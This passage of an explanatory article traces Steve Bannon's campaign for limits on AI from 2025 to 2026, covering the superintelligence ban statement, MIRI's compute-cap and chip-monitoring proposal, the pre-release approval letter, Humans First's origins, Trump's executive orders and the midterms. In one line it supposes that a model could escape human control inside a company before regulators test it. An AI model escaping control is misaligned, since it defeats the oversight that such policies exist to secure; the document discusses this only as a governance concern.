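The government showed no sign of doing so. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and the week before the launch Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

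### Bannon's reasons for signing

At the launch, Bannon gave no public reason for signing. FLI's press release has comments from about a dozen people, including Prince Harry and Stephen Fry, but none from him. Dastin's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reports that he did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

How FLI recruited him is also unclear. O'Brien wrote that the organisers included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement. Bannon and FLI had been on the same side of the fight over state AI laws in June, and FLI's Jason Van Beek was among those who credited Bannon with the result. That could easily have led to an invitation, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

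His earlier remarks suggest several possible reasons for supporting the ban, but some fit it better than others. He had spent much of the year warning about entry-level jobs, and the preamble mentions economic obsolescence. But software far short of superintelligence can do entry-level office work, so the ban would protect few of the young people he was worried about. It also wouldn't break up the companies he called oligarchs or stop them from growing richer on the AI they already sell. The statement doesn't mention China, visas, brain implants or gene editing.

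The demand fits best with Bannon's complaint from that summer that irresponsible people were building something that "must be stopped". Until then he had asked for review and regulation. A prohibition on superintelligence would apply even to a well-regulated company with a responsible owner.

Even so, Bannon's signature shows only that he agreed with the demand. Scher and colleagues point out that people may support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, even if they don't expect anyone to lose control of AI. Or Bannon may have signed mainly to pressure the technology executives around Trump.

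The first condition, that superintelligence should wait for a consensus of scientists, was an odd one for Bannon to accept, because he had attacked "technocrats", including experts, since 2021. He was still distrustful on 6 November, two weeks after the launch, when he mocked AI's "boy geniuses" on War Room and said they were "completely and totally incompetent" outside a very narrow area of technology, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025). But he was talking about the people who run the industry, and he could distrust them and still listen to Hinton.

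The requirement for public support makes the requirement for scientific consensus easier for a populist to accept, because the public could still refuse superintelligence even if every scientist declared it safe. The harder case for Bannon would be if most voters wanted it and scientists still objected, since the statement he signed would keep the prohibition in place.

### Whether a prohibition could work

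Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collected the exchange that followed. Ball argued that somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it was possible unless a global organisation could stop everyone, and that an organisation with that much power would itself be dangerous. He thought people were signing a pleasant sentence but would not like it at all in practice. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

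Ball objected most to the conditions. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". The difficulty seems to be that researchers would have to prove a technology safe while forbidden to develop it.

Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, more convincingly, that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. A country can protect its own children by banning child labour whatever its neighbours do, but giving up superintelligence leaves it exposed if someone else builds it. Tegmark, however, was defending a demand rather than a finished law, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, also said that the statement was not a detailed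 policy proposal and that much work remained. Mowshowitz added that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts they would lose little from the prohibition in the meantime.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, introduced a bill that fills many of the gaps. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would create a federal agency to enforce a ban, set prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pause advanced AI until the agency has rules in place. It defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence as FLI describes it. People who expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence will see the broader definition as a sensible margin of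 safety, but it would prohibit much more than Bannon had endorsed. The ban would also be permanent, with no provision for scientists and the public to lift it.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

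An American law would not bind foreign companies, though the bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of US policy. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but the two countries did nothing to stop others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose that the United States and China lead an agreement and press other countries to join, using economic sanctions if necessary.

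Under the agreement, members would prohibit any training run that used more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs above a hundredth of that. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers get more out of the same amount each year.

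Enforcement would depend on chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, and their supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to track new ones. Anyone whose chips exceeded the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading model that cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the owners were running existing AI models or training new ones.

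The agreement would also restrict some research, which would be harder to police because a better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics or code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance, but how well they would work against a determined government is unknown.

The proposal also offers an answer to Ball's question about how the ban could end. The 2025 full text of *An International Agreement* lists possible conditions for lifting restrictions, including a record, built up over years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Governments would then allow development only in a single project under global monitoring. Researchers could build much of that record on weaker systems, but their solutions might not work on a system smarter than they are.

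Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed FLI's statement, thought an agreement with China was possible. He said President Xi Jinping had personally requested an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. That is a modest precedent, since neither side had to close a laboratory or let in inspectors.

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. In September 2026, after leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race, FLI's executive director welcomed their words but said the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

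The plan would be especially hard to sell to Bannon's audience. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information to other countries and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. The United States and China would be the first members of the council overseeing it. Signing the statement did not commit Bannon to any of this, but a prohibition that left out China would give Americans little protection from a superintelligence built there.

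## Campaigning for limits on AI, November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, about a month after signing the superintelligence statement, Bannon attacked Trump's AI policy on air. The administration had pledged billions of dollars for AI infrastructure. Bannon called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and said it could "crush the working class". AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*, which relays the remarks from ABC News, adds that he expected Trump's support for AI to bring Republicans major losses in the 2026 midterm and 2028 presidential elections.

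Bannon went on to name lost jobs and lost votes as the harms, although the phrase about mankind sounds like a warning of extinction. In December he told Axios that catering to "arrogant" technology companies was a trap for Trump, because his most committed supporters would reject it. He said that people across America detested the "broligarchs", his word for the technology billionaires, and that the "tech bros" would be "the first to jump ship" when the midterm campaign turned ugly. This let him present an attack on Trump's policy as advice about Trump's own interests.

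The White House answered that AI would make workers more productive, and that building data centres and power plants would create jobs in construction, manufacturing and energy. Axios thought the economic data supported Bannon's fear, since manufacturers were cutting jobs while the AI sector boomed. But it also blamed Trump's tariffs for worsening the manufacturers' troubles, so the figures are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

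### The December order

By then Congress had twice refused to block state AI laws, first in the summer and again when Republican leaders tried to add a clause to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law that would override any state law that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*).

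An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the existing laws would stay in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. But any state considering a new one now had to expect a federal lawsuit. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Hawley objected to the order.

Bannon told Mitchell in January 2026 that the battle over AI regulation "dwarfs everything else" behind the scenes. He thought the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, were by far the strongest side on paper because Musk, Sacks and the White House technology office were on their side. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, said the groups opposing them made up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. He counted populists, family campaigners and people worried about China, but gave no source for the figure.

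Bannon also said the loss of entry-level jobs he had predicted was already happening, and that fear of it was a major reason Trump was losing young voters. Mitchell cites polling in which Trump's approval among Generation Z had fallen 42 points in a year, but the polling as she reports it doesn't show that AI caused the drop. Joe Allen, interviewed for the same article, did not think AI could yet take Americans' jobs, though he expected drastic losses if the systems kept improving.

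Allen wanted the states to "throw sand in the gears" of the AI companies. He still doubted that politics could solve the problem and thought the outcome would depend mostly on what the public would accept. He also suggested that Bernie Sanders might work with a prominent Republican on the issue.

### Principles in March, government approval in May

In March 2026 Bannon signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI organised. Its 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's agency and liberty, preventing the concentration of power, and holding AI companies accountable. The declaration is much broader than the October statement and closer to Bannon's older complaints about techno-feudalism, by which he means the concentration of power. But a principle such as accountability can support many different laws, so his signature did not commit him to any particular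 one.

The letter he signed in May was far more specific. In it, more than 60 Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios' *Scoop*. The organiser was Humans First, a conservative campaign group chaired by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the signatories wanted Trump to impose the requirement by executive order and compared it to aircraft certification and the controls on nuclear material.

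Under such a system, a company could still build any model, but it would have to submit it to the government and get permission before selling it. Officials would test whether the model could help someone design a biological weapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. In October, Bannon had asked for a ban on building superintelligence.

The May demand is easier to enforce, because a regulator can tell whether a model has been released. It would also apply to models that already exist or soon will. But it offers less protection against an AI that escapes human control, since a model could escape control inside the company before anyone submitted it for approval. It would do almost nothing for the young office workers Bannon talks about most, because a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still do their jobs. Officials could also approve a model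 without the "strong public buy-in" he had endorsed in October.

### Where Humans First came from

On the day of the letter, the Washington Examiner asked in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) whether Kremer was the conservative face of someone else's movement. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many regard advanced AI as one of the world's greatest dangers. The article traced Humans First to a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

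Humans First had also changed its politics in the spring. Spitfire News attended one of its town halls, held in a New York church in March. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing campaigning and described the group as nonpartisan. Allen was also there. He had left War Room after five years to help start the group, but still went on the show to promote its tour. A month later Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, who said the left and right worked too differently for the original idea to succeed.

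Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, charged that the group was packaging a regulatory programme to appeal to conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, put effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years and said the movement hired Republican lobbyists as cover. That total includes general grant-making and spending on left-of-centre causes, so it does not show how much was spent on AI policy.

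Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center for AI Safety money for several years, that Humans First was independent before she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. "I don't know who he is," she said. Her answer addresses the group's current funding but does not refute the account of its origins. One of the group's organisers had already told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety incubated it.

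The critics are right about where Humans First began, but they have not shown that anyone outside the group now directs it. Their charge also explains little about Bannon, who had been attacking AI companies for years before the group existed. It may explain more about the policy he adopted. War Room had never had much of a legislative programme for AI, and two other signatories, Jason Van Beek of FLI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, came from organisations that did. The accelerationists had wealthy backers too, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had supported a $100 million political fund to oppose strict AI rules.

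### Trump's answer in June

Trump was about to sign an order on AI oversight when the letter came out. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that he postponed the ceremony that week and signed a revised version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The change went against Bannon. Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier outline asked companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. After the industry complained of overregulation, Trump cut this to 30 days.

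Companies could also decline to give the government early access. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a passage saying that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government would therefore see some models early, but the order did not give it the power the signatories had asked for, which was to block the release of models it thought dangerous.

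That week Fortune (2026) described War Room as running "episode after episode" against AI companies over copyright theft and job losses.

### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

On 15 September Bannon and Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event that FLI organised in Washington. Several hundred people attended, including clergy, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The previous weekend, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown, and Trump had said their warnings were exaggerated.

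Bannon and Sanders both wanted tougher limits and attacked the industry's power. Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". The two disagreed almost completely on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping at their summit the following week that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. He said this meant no chips, whether legal or from the black market, no "free ride" on American technology, and no stealing it.

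This was an old position of his. On the day of Trump's White House dinner in September 2025, Bannon told the National Conservatism Conference that America must "hard decouple" from China "starting tomorrow morning", according to *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It ‘Existential’ Threat* (Stepman, 2025). He called Beijing the greatest external threat to the country's existence and everything else a sideshow. If he meant that literally, he considered AI less important than China a few weeks before he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

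Bannon also told the Assembly that Congress would take too long to slow AI down. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said, as quoted in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). A president can already restrict chip exports under existing law, which would deliver one half of Bannon's programme. The other half, a compulsory approval system for software, would be on much weaker legal ground without a new statute, and the next president could cancel it in a day. The president he was appealing to had also rejected mandatory approval in June and dismissed the case for a slowdown two days before the Assembly.

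### Would cutting off China make a ban possible?

That weekend, House Speaker Mike Johnson had raised the main objection to a moratorium, telling CNN that China would overtake the United States. He said that hurried regulation by Congress would lose the race and threaten every American, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He supported some guardrails but thought the companies should be responsible for safety.

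The objection is fairly weak against the May letter. A company waiting for approval of one model can keep developing the next, so testing delays sales much more than research. Even a 90-day wait would be shorter than China's lag, which Scher and colleagues estimate at six months.

A ban on superintelligence is harder to defend, because American research towards it would have to stop while Chinese research continued. Bannon replies that China can't overtake the US without American help. His argument has some merit, because the best chips for training advanced models are designed in America, and Chinese developers can learn from American models, for instance by training their own models on the answers these give. If much of China's progress depends on such help, halting American research and actually cutting off the help would slow China too, which Johnson did not consider.

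But the US government was moving in the opposite direction. By March 2026 Nvidia had permission from both the US and Chinese governments to sell advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers were supplying more, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a financial interest in selling the chips, had been arguing that restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI. China does already have chips, makes some of its own, and can get more out of each one as training methods improve. A strict cut-off would probably delay China's progress, perhaps considerably, without ever making it safe for America to stop development indefinitely.

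A prohibition with no end date therefore seems to need China's agreement eventually. Sanders's treaty addresses that directly, though it would work only if Xi wanted it and each side could check on the other. Chip controls could help persuade China to negotiate, since America could offer to relax them in return for inspections. The complete separation Bannon wants would gradually weaken that offer by pushing China to build its own supply chain. It would also leave Washington with fewer ways to find out what Chinese laboratories were training.

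He could reply that a treaty with China would be worthless because, in his view, its government wants to destroy America. That is a serious objection to Sanders, but it leaves Bannon no way to keep his own ban in place once China catches up.

### "Super Intelligence" and the company accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the Assembly, Trump hosted industry leaders for lunch at the White House, including Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. "We can't stifle it," Trump said of AI, and he told the executives they "have to self-police", according to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*.

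Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. He called them "almost like a constitution" (CBS News (2026), in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The standards give nobody a legal claim against a company that ignores them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies could still decide how much oversight they would have (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

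The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House announced "The Era of Super Intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, although the order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). He also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI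 Jay Clayton*).

The new name was awkward for anyone who wanted superintelligence banned. In federal documents the word now covered ordinary AI too, including products that millions of people use every day, so a politician who called for a ban could sound as if he wanted to ban chatbots. The legal effect may be small, because a bill can define its own terms.

Bannon has so much airtime that he very likely responded, but it is unclear how. His speech at the Assembly remains the clearest recent account of what he wants. The accord was a defeat by the standard of the letter he had signed in May, whose signatories wrote that companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

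### The midterm forecast

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Bannon had correctly predicted heavy Republican losses a year earlier. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the president's party has lost House seats at nearly every midterm election since the Second World War.

It is much harder to show that Trump's AI policy caused the losses. NPR reported in September that lawmakers and candidates from both parties were addressing voters' worries about AI, so the issue did not divide the parties neatly. AI could have hurt Republicans indirectly, for example if some of Trump's supporters did not vote because they disliked his friendship with the technology companies. Bannon's warning about the "trap" was partly about those supporters, but there is no good evidence that many of them failed to vote for this reason.

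Bannon's prediction that the "tech bros" would desert Trump once the campaign turned ugly also looks poor, at least up to the end of September. Several of the most prominent were having lunch with Trump five weeks before the vote.

Bannon had better evidence for his claim that the public distrusted what the industry was building. In December 2025 Axios described deep concern about AI in "poll after poll", especially among young people and those worried about their jobs. But people who worry about AI may still vote on other issues. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill to limit AI will still need Trump's signature unless they can override a veto.
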